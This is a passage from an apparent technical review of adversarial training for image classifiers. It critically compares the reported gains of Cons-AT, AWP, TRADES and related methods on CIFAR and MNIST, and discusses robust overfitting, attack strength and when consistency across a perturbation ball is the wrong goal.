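The size of the gain may not carry over to other training setups. With crop and flip, TRADES scored 12 points lower here than in the experiments of Tack and colleagues, who used a similar network but a different optimiser and schedule. Kozyra and Reinert also report another run of TRADES without augmentation that scored 18.9%, about three points lower than the one in the table. A difference of 12.4 points is much larger than this gap between runs, but the 1.3 points that TASER added with flips is smaller.

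The last column shows the kind of interaction that the Cons-AT ablation can't measure. The same penalty added 7.4 points without augmentation and subtracted 8.7 points with flips and crops. Kozyra and Reinert suggest that their estimate of the image distribution, which they kept fixed, didn't suit the augmented images, though they didn't test this separately. The consistency loss in Cons-AT uses no such estimate, so it may behave differently. But a result for a new loss with one set of augmentations is little evidence of its effect with another.

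### An explanation through flat minima

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a general theory of why augmentation helps. A flat minimum is a setting of the parameters at which the training loss is low and stays low if the parameters change slightly. Their argument has three steps:

1. A small change to the parameters has the same effect on the output as some small change to the input.
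2. If augmentation makes the loss low throughout a small ball around each training image, the loss also stays low for a range of parameter changes, so the minimum is flatter.
3. A flatter minimum gives a lower upper bound on the error when test images differ from training images.

A model that predicts θ·x, with one input x and one parameter θ, illustrates the first two steps. If θ = 3 and the training inputs are 2 and 4, raising θ by 0.1 raises the predictions by 0.2 and 0.4. Raising the inputs by 0.067 and 0.133 instead would have the same effect. So if the loss is low for every input within 0.133 of a training input, it is also low for every θ between 2.9 and 3.1.

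The theory assumes that an augmentation can produce every point in some ball around the image. Crop and flip produce at most 162 separate views, so they don't meet this condition, and the theorem can't explain their large effect in the TASER experiments. Rotations and colour changes also reach only a small part of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Yoo and Yoon check the condition by measuring how many augmented images lie close to the original. With AugMix on CIFAR-100, about 10% were within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. This doesn't show whether the augmented images cover every direction, as the theorem requires.

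They also trained WideResNet-40-2 networks on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and no adversarial training. RandAugment is a simpler relative of AutoAugment, and PixMix blends other pictures into the image. The errors were:

| Augmentation | Corrupted images | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
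| PixMix | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |

All three augmentations led to flatter minima by each of the paper's measures. They greatly reduced the error on corrupted images and reduced the error under the ℓ2 attack, but the ℓ∞ attack still succeeded on almost every image.

Flatness didn't always go with robustness, either. DeepAugment, which alters images with a neural network, gave the flattest minimum on one measure, scoring 67 compared with 167 for ordinary training. Yet the error under the ℓ2 attack was 91.1%, higher than without DeepAugment. On another measure, its minimum was slightly sharper than ordinary training's, so the conclusion depends on how one measures flatness. And because these networks never trained on attacked images, the experiments can't show whether flatter minima explain the benefit of AutoAugment in adversarial training.

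## What the consistency loss adds to adversarial training

Tack and colleagues credit Cons-AT with higher robust accuracy, higher clean accuracy and better resistance to changes not seen in training. In most of their comparisons, the gains include the effect of AutoAugment, which the baselines did not use. The results also depend on the attack used for evaluation and on when training stopped.

### Raising the peak or preventing the fall

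Because standard AT suffers from robust overfitting, a new method can improve the fully trained model by raising the peak in test robust accuracy, by reducing the fall that follows, or by doing both:

gain at the last checkpoint = gain at the best checkpoint + reduction in the fall

On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet-18, standard AT's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 47.63% and fell 7.20 points to 40.43% by the last checkpoint. Cons-AT peaked at 49.05% and fell 0.48 points to 48.57%. Cons-AT therefore finished 8.14 points ahead, with 1.42 points coming from the higher peak and 6.72 from the smaller fall. Early stopping avoids the 7.20-point fall without an added loss term, so someone who already stops early gains at most 1.42 points by switching to Cons-AT.

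A method can keep robustness from falling late in training without raising its peak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a reformulation of adversarial training whose best and last checkpoints perform similarly. It was about as robust as the baselines when a held-out validation set was used to select the checkpoints, but much more robust when the methods were compared at their last checkpoints. ReBAT, the method in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), achieves both. It treats training as a game between the model and the attacker, and keeps the model from gaining too large an advantage. On a PreAct-ResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy was 51.13% at the best checkpoint and 51.22% at the last, about two points above the best checkpoint of Cons-AT.

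Preventing the fall is still useful to someone who can't choose a checkpoint reliably. In *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023), the best checkpoint of standard AT beat the final model of the paper's own method, but robust accuracy changed so steeply around the peak that early stopping might miss it. But Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points when they used 1,000 held-out images to choose the checkpoint. That many images are easy to spare from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, but not from a dataset of 5,000.

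### Robust accuracy under AutoAttack

Tack and colleagues mostly discuss fully trained models, but they also report results for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy without and with Cons-AT for ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The smaller network is a PreAct-ResNet-18 and the larger one is a WideResNet-34-10.

| Dataset and network | Base method | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
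|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | Standard AT | 40.43% → 48.57% (+8.14) | 47.63% → 49.05% (+1.42) |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | TRADES | 46.32% → 47.68% (+1.36) | 49.32% → 49.01% (−0.31) |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | MART | 43.46% → 48.91% (+5.45) | 46.74% → 48.95% (+2.21) |
| CIFAR-10, larger | Standard AT | 45.62% → 52.36% (+6.74) | 51.24% → 54.08% (+2.84) |
| CIFAR-10, larger | TRADES | 46.17% → 51.94% (+5.77) | 53.02% → 53.11% (+0.09) |
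| CIFAR-10, larger | MART | 44.96% → 52.41% (+7.45) | 50.62% → 53.33% (+2.71) |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | Standard AT | 19.85% → 24.55% (+4.70) | 25.38% → 25.52% (+0.14) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, smaller | Standard AT | 9.63% → 15.69% (+6.06) | 16.03% → 16.90% (+0.87) |

The consistency loss improves robustness by an average of 5.7 points at the last checkpoint and 1.2 at the best, so almost four fifths of the improvement in fully trained models comes from preventing the drop in robustness after the best checkpoint. In four of the eight rows (the two TRADES rows, the CIFAR-100 row and the Tiny-ImageNet row), the baseline at its best checkpoint is more robust than the fully trained Cons-AT model.

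Tack and colleagues write that their loss consistently improves accuracy at both the best and last checkpoints, but the best accuracy of TRADES on the smaller network did not improve. They also highlight TRADES on the larger network, where the drop from best to last accuracy shrank from 6.85 points to 1.17. The best accuracy there rose by only 0.09 points.

Tack and colleagues trained standard AT and Cons-AT five times each on CIFAR-10 to measure how much the results vary by chance. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.71% for standard AT and 48.87% for Cons-AT, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.14 points. These averages are close to the last-checkpoint scores, and the paper gives no standard deviations for the best checkpoint. If they are similar, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Chance would then be unlikely to explain a gain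 of 1.42 points, but changes of −0.31, 0.09 and 0.14 points are too small to distinguish from zero.

The last-checkpoint gain also depends on how much the baseline overfits. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) reports standard AT on the same type of network at 47.72% for the best checkpoint and 42.60% for the last. The best score is within 0.1 points of Tack and colleagues' baseline, but the last is 2.2 points higher. Against the 2024 baseline, Cons-AT's gain at the end of training would be 6.0 points instead of 8.1.

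### Why PGD shows larger gains

Gains at the best checkpoint look much larger under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack, averaging 3.9 points over the same eight rows. On CIFAR-100, the best checkpoint's accuracy rose from 29.65% to 32.24% under PGD-100, but by only 0.14 points under AutoAttack. The gain is larger under PGD-100 in every row of the table.

PGD overstates the robustness of Cons-AT more than that of standard AT, partly because it maximises cross-entropy, which seems to be a less effective objective for attacking a Cons-AT model. On CIFAR-10, the CW attack, which uses the gap between logits, lowers the accuracy of standard AT's best checkpoint by 2.0 points more than PGD-100 does. For Cons-AT, the difference is 4.7 points.

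Tack and colleagues tested whether Cons-AT depends on masked gradients by attacking a separate WideResNet-34-10 and showing the resulting images to their smaller models. On images made with PGD-100, accuracy was 68.25% for standard AT and 74.21% for Cons-AT. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on masked gradients. The AutoAttack results partly support this, since a gain remains on most rows, but the transfer attack is a weak test. Accuracy under it was higher than under a direct PGD-100 attack, by 23.4 points for standard AT and 17.8 points for Cons-AT, so it could not detect that PGD overstates the gain by a few points.

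The choice of attack also affects which checkpoint counts as the best. For MART with Cons-AT on the larger network, the last checkpoint scored 57.46% under CW and the "best" one 56.24%. Tack and colleagues used no validation set, so they apparently used test images to select the best checkpoints for both the baselines and Cons-AT.

### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy rose in all eight rows, at both checkpoints. For the standard AT rows, the figures are:

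| Dataset and network | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 84.57% → 86.45% | 83.43% → 85.25% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 86.37% → 89.82% | 87.55% → 89.93% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 57.13% → 62.73% | 57.10% → 61.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, smaller | 41.54% → 50.15% | 45.26% → 49.46% |

The consistency loss produces larger and steadier gains in clean accuracy than in robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. The clean accuracy gains matter because robust training normally lowers clean accuracy. For TRADES on the smaller network, clean accuracy rose from 82.13% to 83.55%, though robust accuracy at the best checkpoint didn't improve.

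Some of the gain at the best checkpoint may come from that checkpoint falling later in training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) softens the training labels and reduces the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 5.62 points to 3.2. The best checkpoints then lie closer to the end of training, which improves clean accuracy in most settings. Cons-AT could have the same effect. MART's clean accuracy on the smaller network was 77.00% at its best checkpoint and 82.63% at its last, so a later best checkpoint could alone explain the rise to 81.89% with Cons-AT.

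A later peak can't explain why one fully trained model outperforms another. On CIFAR-10, switching from crop and flip to AutoAugment raised the fully trained model's clean accuracy by 0.84 points, and adding the consistency loss raised it by another 1.04. Addepalli and colleagues tested the parts of DAJAT separately and likewise credit its JS term with higher clean accuracy, along with better convergence in training, although that term compares clean views instead of attacked ones.

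### Other radii and norms

An attacker need not respect the ball that the defender used in training. Tack and colleagues trained their smaller networks against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, then attacked the models with other radii and norms. The CIFAR-10 results under PGD-100, apparently for fully trained models, were:

| Attack | Standard AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 65.93% → 73.74% | 68.30% → 70.33% | 67.76% → 72.67% |
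| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 19.23% → 23.47% | 24.17% → 26.52% | 23.36% → 30.31% |
| ℓ2, 150/255 | 52.56% → 65.81% | 56.14% → 63.70% | 57.17% → 66.17% |
| ℓ2, 300/255 | 25.68% → 36.87% | 28.94% → 39.16% | 30.98% → 43.76% |
| ℓ1, 2000/255 | 45.96% → 58.66% | 44.08% → 56.48% | 46.61% → 60.57% |
| ℓ1, 4000/255 | 36.85% → 50.79% | 29.58% → 48.32% | 34.63% → 54.19% |

An ℓ1 budget of 4000/255 lets the attacker change 15 values in the image from black to white, or all 3,072 values by about 1.3 levels each. Concentrated changes like the first lie far outside the training ball. The reported gains are largest against this attack, with TRADES improving by 18.7 points.

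It is uncertain how much the consistency loss contributed to these gains. The baselines used only crop and flip augmentation and had overfitted by the end of training. Tack and colleagues give no scores for the baselines' best checkpoints or for models with AutoAugment but no consistency loss, so the 18.7 points cannot be divided among wider augmentation, less overfitting and the consistency loss.

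The ℓ1 attack also looks weak. On Tiny-ImageNet, doubling the ℓ2 radius lowered the accuracy of Cons-AT from 40.06% to 30.62%, but doubling the ℓ1 radius lowered it only from 43.90% to 42.65%. An attack that does little better with twice the radius is probably missing many adversarial examples. AutoAttack removed much of the gain measured with PGD-100 inside the training ball, and it might also remove much of the ℓ1 gain.

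Scores under the ℓ1 attack also vary between runs. Tack and colleagues list standard AT on CIFAR-100 twice, with slightly different clean accuracies, which suggests two separate models. At an ℓ1 radius of 4000/255, one scores 27.29% and the other 21.48%. Cons-AT scores 32.75%, so its gain is either 5.5 or 11.3 points, depending on the baseline. The results still convincingly favor Cons-AT, which is ahead in every comparison, but the exact size of a gain is unreliable.

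### Training against ℓ2 changes

Tack and colleagues also trained models directly against ℓ2 changes of up to 128/255. For these models, they added colour changes and Cutout to crop and flip instead of using AutoAugment. The consistency loss raised the accuracy of standard AT's best checkpoint under AutoAttack, with the same ℓ2 limit, from 37.79% to 39.23% on CIFAR-100 and from 34.46% to 36.99% on Tiny-ImageNet. Both gains are larger than those for the ℓ∞ norm.

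The reported gain on CIFAR-10, from 65.07% to 70.40%, is larger still but doubtful. The best checkpoints of Cons-AT with standard AT and with TRADES have identical clean, PGD-20 and PGD-100 accuracies to two decimal places, and their AutoAttack scores are 70.40% and 70.39%. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree this closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The last checkpoints don't match in this way, and for them Cons-AT raised standard AT from 61.88% to 68.07%.

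The consistency loss lowered accuracy in one test with perturbations outside the training ball. On CIFAR-10, adding it to standard adversarial training (Cons-AT) reduced accuracy from 41.98% to 41.25% under PGD-100 with a doubled ℓ2 radius, although adding it to TRADES raised accuracy by 9.5 points under the same attack.

### Image corruptions and small training sets

Cons-AT also lowered the average error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. With ℓ∞ training, the error fell from 24.03% to 21.83% for standard AT, from 25.50% to 23.95% for TRADES and from 26.20% to 24.41% for MART. A network without adversarial training had an error of 27.02%. On zoom blur, which isn't among the augmentations, the error was 19.8% with Cons-AT and 25.8% without adversarial training.

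This test uses no attack, so a weak attack can't have inflated the gains. In the component ablation, the consistency loss contributed more of the improvement than the augmentation did. But the norm used in training has a larger effect. Standard AT against ℓ2 changes had an error of only 17.81%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 15.27%. Someone concerned mainly with corruptions would do better to use AugMix without attacks, which reached an error of 11.2%, though with a different network and a slightly different set of corruptions.

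Tack and colleagues then trained on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, down to a tenth of the training set. With 5,000 images, Cons-AT had a robust accuracy of 41.2% under PGD-100, compared with 34.7% for adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). They attribute the advantage to the wide range of augmentations that Cons-AT uses. Extra variety plausibly helps most when there are few images. But the test didn't include a model trained with AutoAugment and no consistency loss, so it doesn't show that the consistency loss helps more when data are scarce.

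### Comparison with weight perturbation

AWP (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) is also meant to prevent robust overfitting. It changes the network's parameters slightly in a direction that raises the adversarial loss, and trains the model to keep its loss low despite this change, which leads to a flatter minimum. AWP doesn't compare predictions for two views of an image, so its results give some idea of how well a method can do without a consistency loss of that kind.

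For networks fully trained with standard AT as the base method, Tack and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 80.34% | 55.39% | 49.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cons-AT | 86.45% | 56.38% | 48.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 52.91% | 30.06% | 24.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cons-AT | 62.73% | 30.62% | 24.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AWP | 40.25% | 20.64% | 15.26% |
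| Tiny-ImageNet | Cons-AT | 50.15% | 21.24% | 15.69% |

AWP and Cons-AT have similar robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with AWP one point ahead on CIFAR-10 and Cons-AT slightly ahead on the other two datasets. But Cons-AT leads by 6 to 10 points in clean accuracy. Compared with standard AT, AWP lowered clean accuracy on all three datasets, while Cons-AT raised it.

Cons-AT also did better than AWP against the unseen norms. On CIFAR-10, it scored 65.81% at an ℓ2 radius of 150/255, compared with 61.39% for AWP, and 50.79% at an ℓ1 radius of 4000/255, compared with 48.37%. AWP also limits overfitting, so these gains are smaller than those over standard AT. On the ℓ1 attack, Cons-AT is 13.9 points ahead of standard AT but only 2.4 points ahead of AWP.

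AWP's robust accuracy in these tests is close to what others have measured. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* reports 49.64% for AWP on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint and 50.34% at the best. AWP's best-checkpoint figure is 1.3 points above Cons-AT's, although the two figures come from different papers.

The methods aren't strict alternatives, since one can perturb the parameters while training with a consistency loss, as DAJAT does.

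### Training cost

Each epoch of Cons-AT takes about twice as much computation as an epoch of standard AT, but Cons-AT keeps almost all of its robust accuracy when trained for half as many epochs. Cons-AT over 100 epochs and standard AT over 200 both require about 110 million forward and backward passes on the CIFAR-10 training set. With this equal computation, Cons-AT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 8.1 points higher at the end of training. The consistency loss adds no computation at inference.

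Early stopping also changes this comparison, because standard AT usually peaks about halfway through a 200-epoch schedule. Stopping there takes roughly half the computation and gives 47.63%. The shorter version of Cons-AT reaches 48.50%, about 0.9 points more, but uses about twice as much computation as the early-stopped run.

Parameter averaging is a competing method that takes less compute because it needs no extra attacks. In their 2026 paper on robust alignment, Wang and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 49.89%, which is 0.8 points above the best checkpoint of Cons-AT. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 83.50% against 85.25%.

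### The 2026 re-run

Wang and colleagues also retrained Cons-AT as a baseline for their own method, starting from Tack and colleagues' code. They trained each model three times, chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy and averaged the results. The AutoAttack scores for the ℓ∞ norm, with the spread between runs, and the accompanying changes in clean accuracy were:

| Dataset | Network | Standard AT | Cons-AT | Change | Clean accuracy |
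|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 46.74 ± 0.37% | 47.72 ± 0.22% | +0.98 | +0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.96 ± 0.26% | 50.83 ± 0.37% | −0.13 | −0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 25.02 ± 0.19% | 25.39 ± 0.30% | +0.37 | +1.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 27.27 ± 0.20% | 27.74 ± 0.31% | +0.47 | +0.89 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 17.07 ± 0.17% | 17.60 ± 0.23% | +0.53 | +0.22 |
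| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 20.00 ± 0.16% | 20.64 ± 0.22% | +0.64 | +2.33 |

Robust accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons, and the average gain across all six was about half a point. The gains on Tiny-ImageNet are larger than the spread between runs, but those on CIFAR-100 are closer to that spread. Cons-AT improved neither measure on CIFAR-10 with the wider network. Tack and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.84 points on CIFAR-10 with a somewhat deeper WideResNet.

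Augmentation may explain much of this difference. The appendix on the experimental setup lists only crop and flip, not AutoAugment. If the Cons-AT models also trained this way, the re-run tests the combination missing from the original ablation, a consistency loss with only the usual augmentations. Its results then suggest that the loss by itself raises the best attainable robust accuracy by about half a point. Some of that gain may come from training on two views per update. But two views that differ only by a crop and a flip may be too similar for the loss to have much effect, so it could contribute more with AutoAugment.

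The training schedule also differed. Wang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, which left little time for robust overfitting. They don't report results for the last checkpoints, so the re-run doesn't test the claim that Cons-AT prevents this overfitting.

Plain TRADES did about as well as Cons-AT in the same experiments. It scored 47.62% on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18 and 51.88% with the WideResNet, but its clean accuracy was 3.8 and 1.6 points lower. For the ℓ2 norm, Cons-AT raised the AutoAttack accuracy of standard AT by 1.10 points on CIFAR-10, 0.65 on CIFAR-100 and 1.69 on Tiny-ImageNet. These gains are again larger than the ℓ∞ gains on the same ResNet-18, but well below the doubtful 5.3 points that Tack and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

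### Other tests of the method

Zhang and colleagues had already compared Cons-AT with their mean-teacher method in 2022. Their figures differ from those of Tack and colleagues, so they probably trained the models themselves. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, they found:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | Gap at last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 83.62% | 46.96% | 42.05 |
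| With Cons-AT | 84.73% | 49.16% | 17.64 |
| TRADES | 82.69% | 49.57% | 26.17 |
| With Cons-AT | 82.94% | 49.34% | 12.25 |

Cons-AT more than halved the gap between training and test robustness for both base methods. With TRADES, however, it made the best checkpoint slightly less robust, and Tack and colleagues found much the same. Because the two papers agree, it is doubtful that Cons-AT improves the best robustness TRADES reaches on a network of this size.

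Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of 2.2 points with standard adversarial training, more than twice the gain in the 2026 re-run. They also list only crop and flip as augmentations, so augmentation doesn't obviously explain the difference. Their training schedule was longer, with 200 epochs and the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, and their results may come from single runs.

*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) compares Cons-AT with a different penalty, DAIR, in the same training setup. Its figures for Cons-AT are the same as those of Tack and colleagues, so it doesn't provide another test of that method. DAIR penalizes differences between the losses on two versions of an image, rather than between the predictions. With cross-entropy as the loss, the two predictions can still divide probability differently among the wrong classes.

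The DAIR model selected for robustness scored 57.22% under PGD-20, compared with 57.53% for Cons-AT, and the two had almost the same clean accuracy. Agreement about the wrong classes, which Tack and colleagues consider important, may therefore add very little. But PGD-20 is too weak an attack to settle this, since much of Cons-AT's gain under PGD disappears under AutoAttack.

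## Where consistency should not be demanded

Consistency training assumes that the true class is the same throughout the perturbation ball. If a small change turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a model that still predicts "3" is consistent but wrong, and a consistency loss would have trained it to make that mistake. Even where the class stays the same, the correct confidence may change.

### Small changes that alter the true class

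Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study altered images that people assign to a new class while the model keeps its old prediction. If O(x) is the class that people see in x, an invariance-based adversarial example is an input x\* with

- ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε;
- F(x\*) = F(x), where the model classified x correctly;
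- O(x\*) ≠ O(x), with x\* still showing a recognisable class.

An invariance-based adversarial example changes the class that people see but not the model's prediction, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced these examples for changes of any size that leave a network's internal features the same. Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change and look only at the final prediction. The usual robust accuracy can't detect these mistakes, because it compares the prediction for the changed input x\* with the label of the original input x.

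They tested the idea on MNIST, the only dataset on which models resist fairly large changes. Its pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and they allowed changes of up to 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. Their automated method works as follows:

1. Take a test image and choose a different digit as the target.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of that digit, and pick the version closest to the test image.
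3. Move each pixel of the test image towards that version by at most ε.

One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Permitted change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

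Another automated attack was designed to change as few pixels as possible, with no limit on how much each one changed. It succeeded on 55% of images and altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

A network adversarially trained with ε = 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% under PGD at that radius. On images that people labelled differently after a change of up to 0.3, it never agreed with the new label, while an undefended network agreed 33% of the time. These percentages come from few images, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with increasing ε, those trained with larger ε also agreed with people less often.

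A robustness certificate doesn't prevent the problem. One model from 2019 provably keeps the correct label on 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples with that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers only whether the model keeps the original label.

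### Why a smaller ball is only a partial remedy

Choosing an ε too small to change the class prevents invariance-based examples inside the ball, but leaves larger harmless changes uncovered. Suppose the nearest image of another digit is 0.3 away, while a harmless change in brightness moves the image by 0.5. A ball of radius 0.25 excludes both, and any ball large enough to include the brightness change also includes the other digit.

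Only a distance measure that matches human judgement would distinguish the two changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could use it to classify any image by comparing the image with a single example of each class.

Too much consistency doesn't necessarily lower test accuracy. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. A model can rely on this count and do well on the test set, although people don't recognise an 8 by its brightness. Such a shortcut works only because the dataset's digits are tidy and centred.

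Augmentation can make these shortcuts less useful. Models trained on rotated and shifted digits with an ℓ∞ attack agreed with people more often than models trained on the attack alone, but they still did worse than an undefended network when the training radius was large. Wider augmentation, as in Cons-AT, might therefore reduce the problem, but the study's experiments did not include a consistency loss between views.

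The MNIST results don't show that the premise fails at the radius used for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Both are at least three times the usual 8/255. For ImageNet, they cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Kannan and colleagues tested logit pairing at that radius.

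### How far apart the classes lie

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* supports the premise with measurements of the distance between images of different classes. For every training image, the researchers found the nearest training image with another label. They did the same for every test image, again searching the training set. The smallest ℓ∞ distances were:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | ε in the paper |
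|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN row leaves out three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, also had a few duplicates and very noisy images.

On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.212, or 54 of 255 brightness levels. Balls with a radius of eight levels around two such images therefore can't overlap, so the labels never require two different predictions at the same point.

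The paper proves that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the distance between classes is at least 2ε. The classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. A CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 levels from any other. After an attack of eight levels, it is at most eight levels from its own class and at least 46 from the others, so the prediction can't change.

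Building this classifier requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, not just a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be much more than 54 levels from every cat in the training set, and the nearest training image may show a dog. The paper acknowledges that its measurements cover existing samples and don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the distribution they came from.

Separation also doesn't show that the true class is constant inside each ball. An image may be far from every image of another class in the dataset but close to a possible image of another class that the dataset doesn't contain. In MNIST, the classes are 0.737 apart, more than twice 0.3, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people saw in at least a fifth of their images with changes of at most 0.3.

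Separation does make it unlikely that contradictory labels cause the accuracy lost in adversarial training on these datasets. The paper's experiments suggest that generalisation is the larger problem. Its standard AT model for CIFAR-10 correctly classified about 93% of the training images under PGD-10, but only 43.5% of the test images. Dropout raised test accuracy under this attack from 48.6% to 52.3% for TRADES, but slightly lowered it for standard AT. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

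Some images have no certain class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes being correct at every point in the ball around an image from being correct at the image itself and predicting the same class throughout the ball. If the class is uncertain, being correct everywhere is harder, and consistency no longer ensures it, although the case for consistency treats the two as equivalent.

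### Following the true probabilities

A perturbation can change the probability of the most likely class without changing which class is most likely. For example, an image might have a 90% chance of showing a cat, and a slightly blurred version a 70% chance. "Cat" is the best answer for both, but a model that assigns it 90% in both cases is overconfident about the blurred image.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual training objective confuses these two kinds of constancy. If p\*(x) stands for the true class probabilities at x, the expected form of standard AT minimises the average of

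max over x′ in the ball of KL( p\*(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The target is p\*(x) everywhere in the ball. In the cat example, a model that gives the true probabilities at both points has a loss of 0.116, because KL compares 90% with 70%. A perfectly accurate model therefore doesn't minimise the robust loss. Pang and colleagues replace the target with the true probabilities at the altered point:

max over x′ in the ball of KL( p\*(x′) ‖ p(x′) )

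This objective is called the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It is zero when the classifier predicts the true probabilities, so the definition of robustness no longer puts it in conflict with accuracy.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, or how they change with the input. Pang and colleagues therefore derive bounds that hold when a proper distance replaces KL. Let C be the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities inside the ball. Then

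|usual loss − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual loss + C

In the cat example, with straight-line distance between probabilities, C is 0.28. A model that always gives 90% has a usual loss of zero and a SCORE of 0.28, while one that follows the true probabilities has a usual loss of 0.28 and a SCORE of zero. Reducing the usual loss helps at first, but once it falls below C, further reductions make the model too smooth.

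Pang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting. In a one-dimensional problem with known probabilities, SCORE began to rise when the usual loss reached C, at about 0.12. The explanation is hard to test on CIFAR-10, where C is unknown.

Their practical method is much closer to ordinary training than the theory suggests. It replaces KL with squared distance and keeps the image's original label as the target throughout the ball. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, they found:

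| Method | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | KL | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| Standard AT | Squared distance | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| TRADES | Squared distance | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |

Squared distance raised robust accuracy by one point for standard AT and clean accuracy by two points for TRADES. TRADES also gained robust accuracy, but by no more than the spread between runs.

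These results show that squared distance is a useful loss, but they don't test whether probabilities should vary inside the ball, because the target is constant there. Squared distance also corrects confident mistakes only weakly, so the hardest images have less influence on training, and that alone might explain the gains.

The proposal doesn't deal with invariance-based examples either. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class is constant in the ball and evaluate their models in the usual way.

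### Inputs near the decision boundary

Consistency is hardest to achieve for images that the model classifies correctly but only just. A full attack carries such an image far across the decision boundary, and training must then move the boundary a long way to restore the correct prediction. Researchers have given opposite advice about these images, as Wang and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper on robust alignment:

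- GAIRAT gives them more weight in the loss, on the grounds that they are the least robust. MAIL does the same with a different measure of how close an image is to the boundary.
- MMA adapts the size of the perturbation to each image's distance from the boundary. HAT also tries to avoid excessive margins, using artificial helper examples.

Wang and colleagues list published results for all four on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. The first row is their own run of standard AT.

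| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 56.56 ± 0.28% | 25.02 ± 0.19% |
| GAIRAT | 58.43 ± 0.28% | 17.54 ± 0.33% |
| MAIL | 60.74 ± 0.15% | 22.44 ± 0.53% |
| MMA | 60.60 ± 0.60% | 18.40 ± 0.20% |
| HAT | 59.19 ± 0.07% | 23.75 ± 0.14% |

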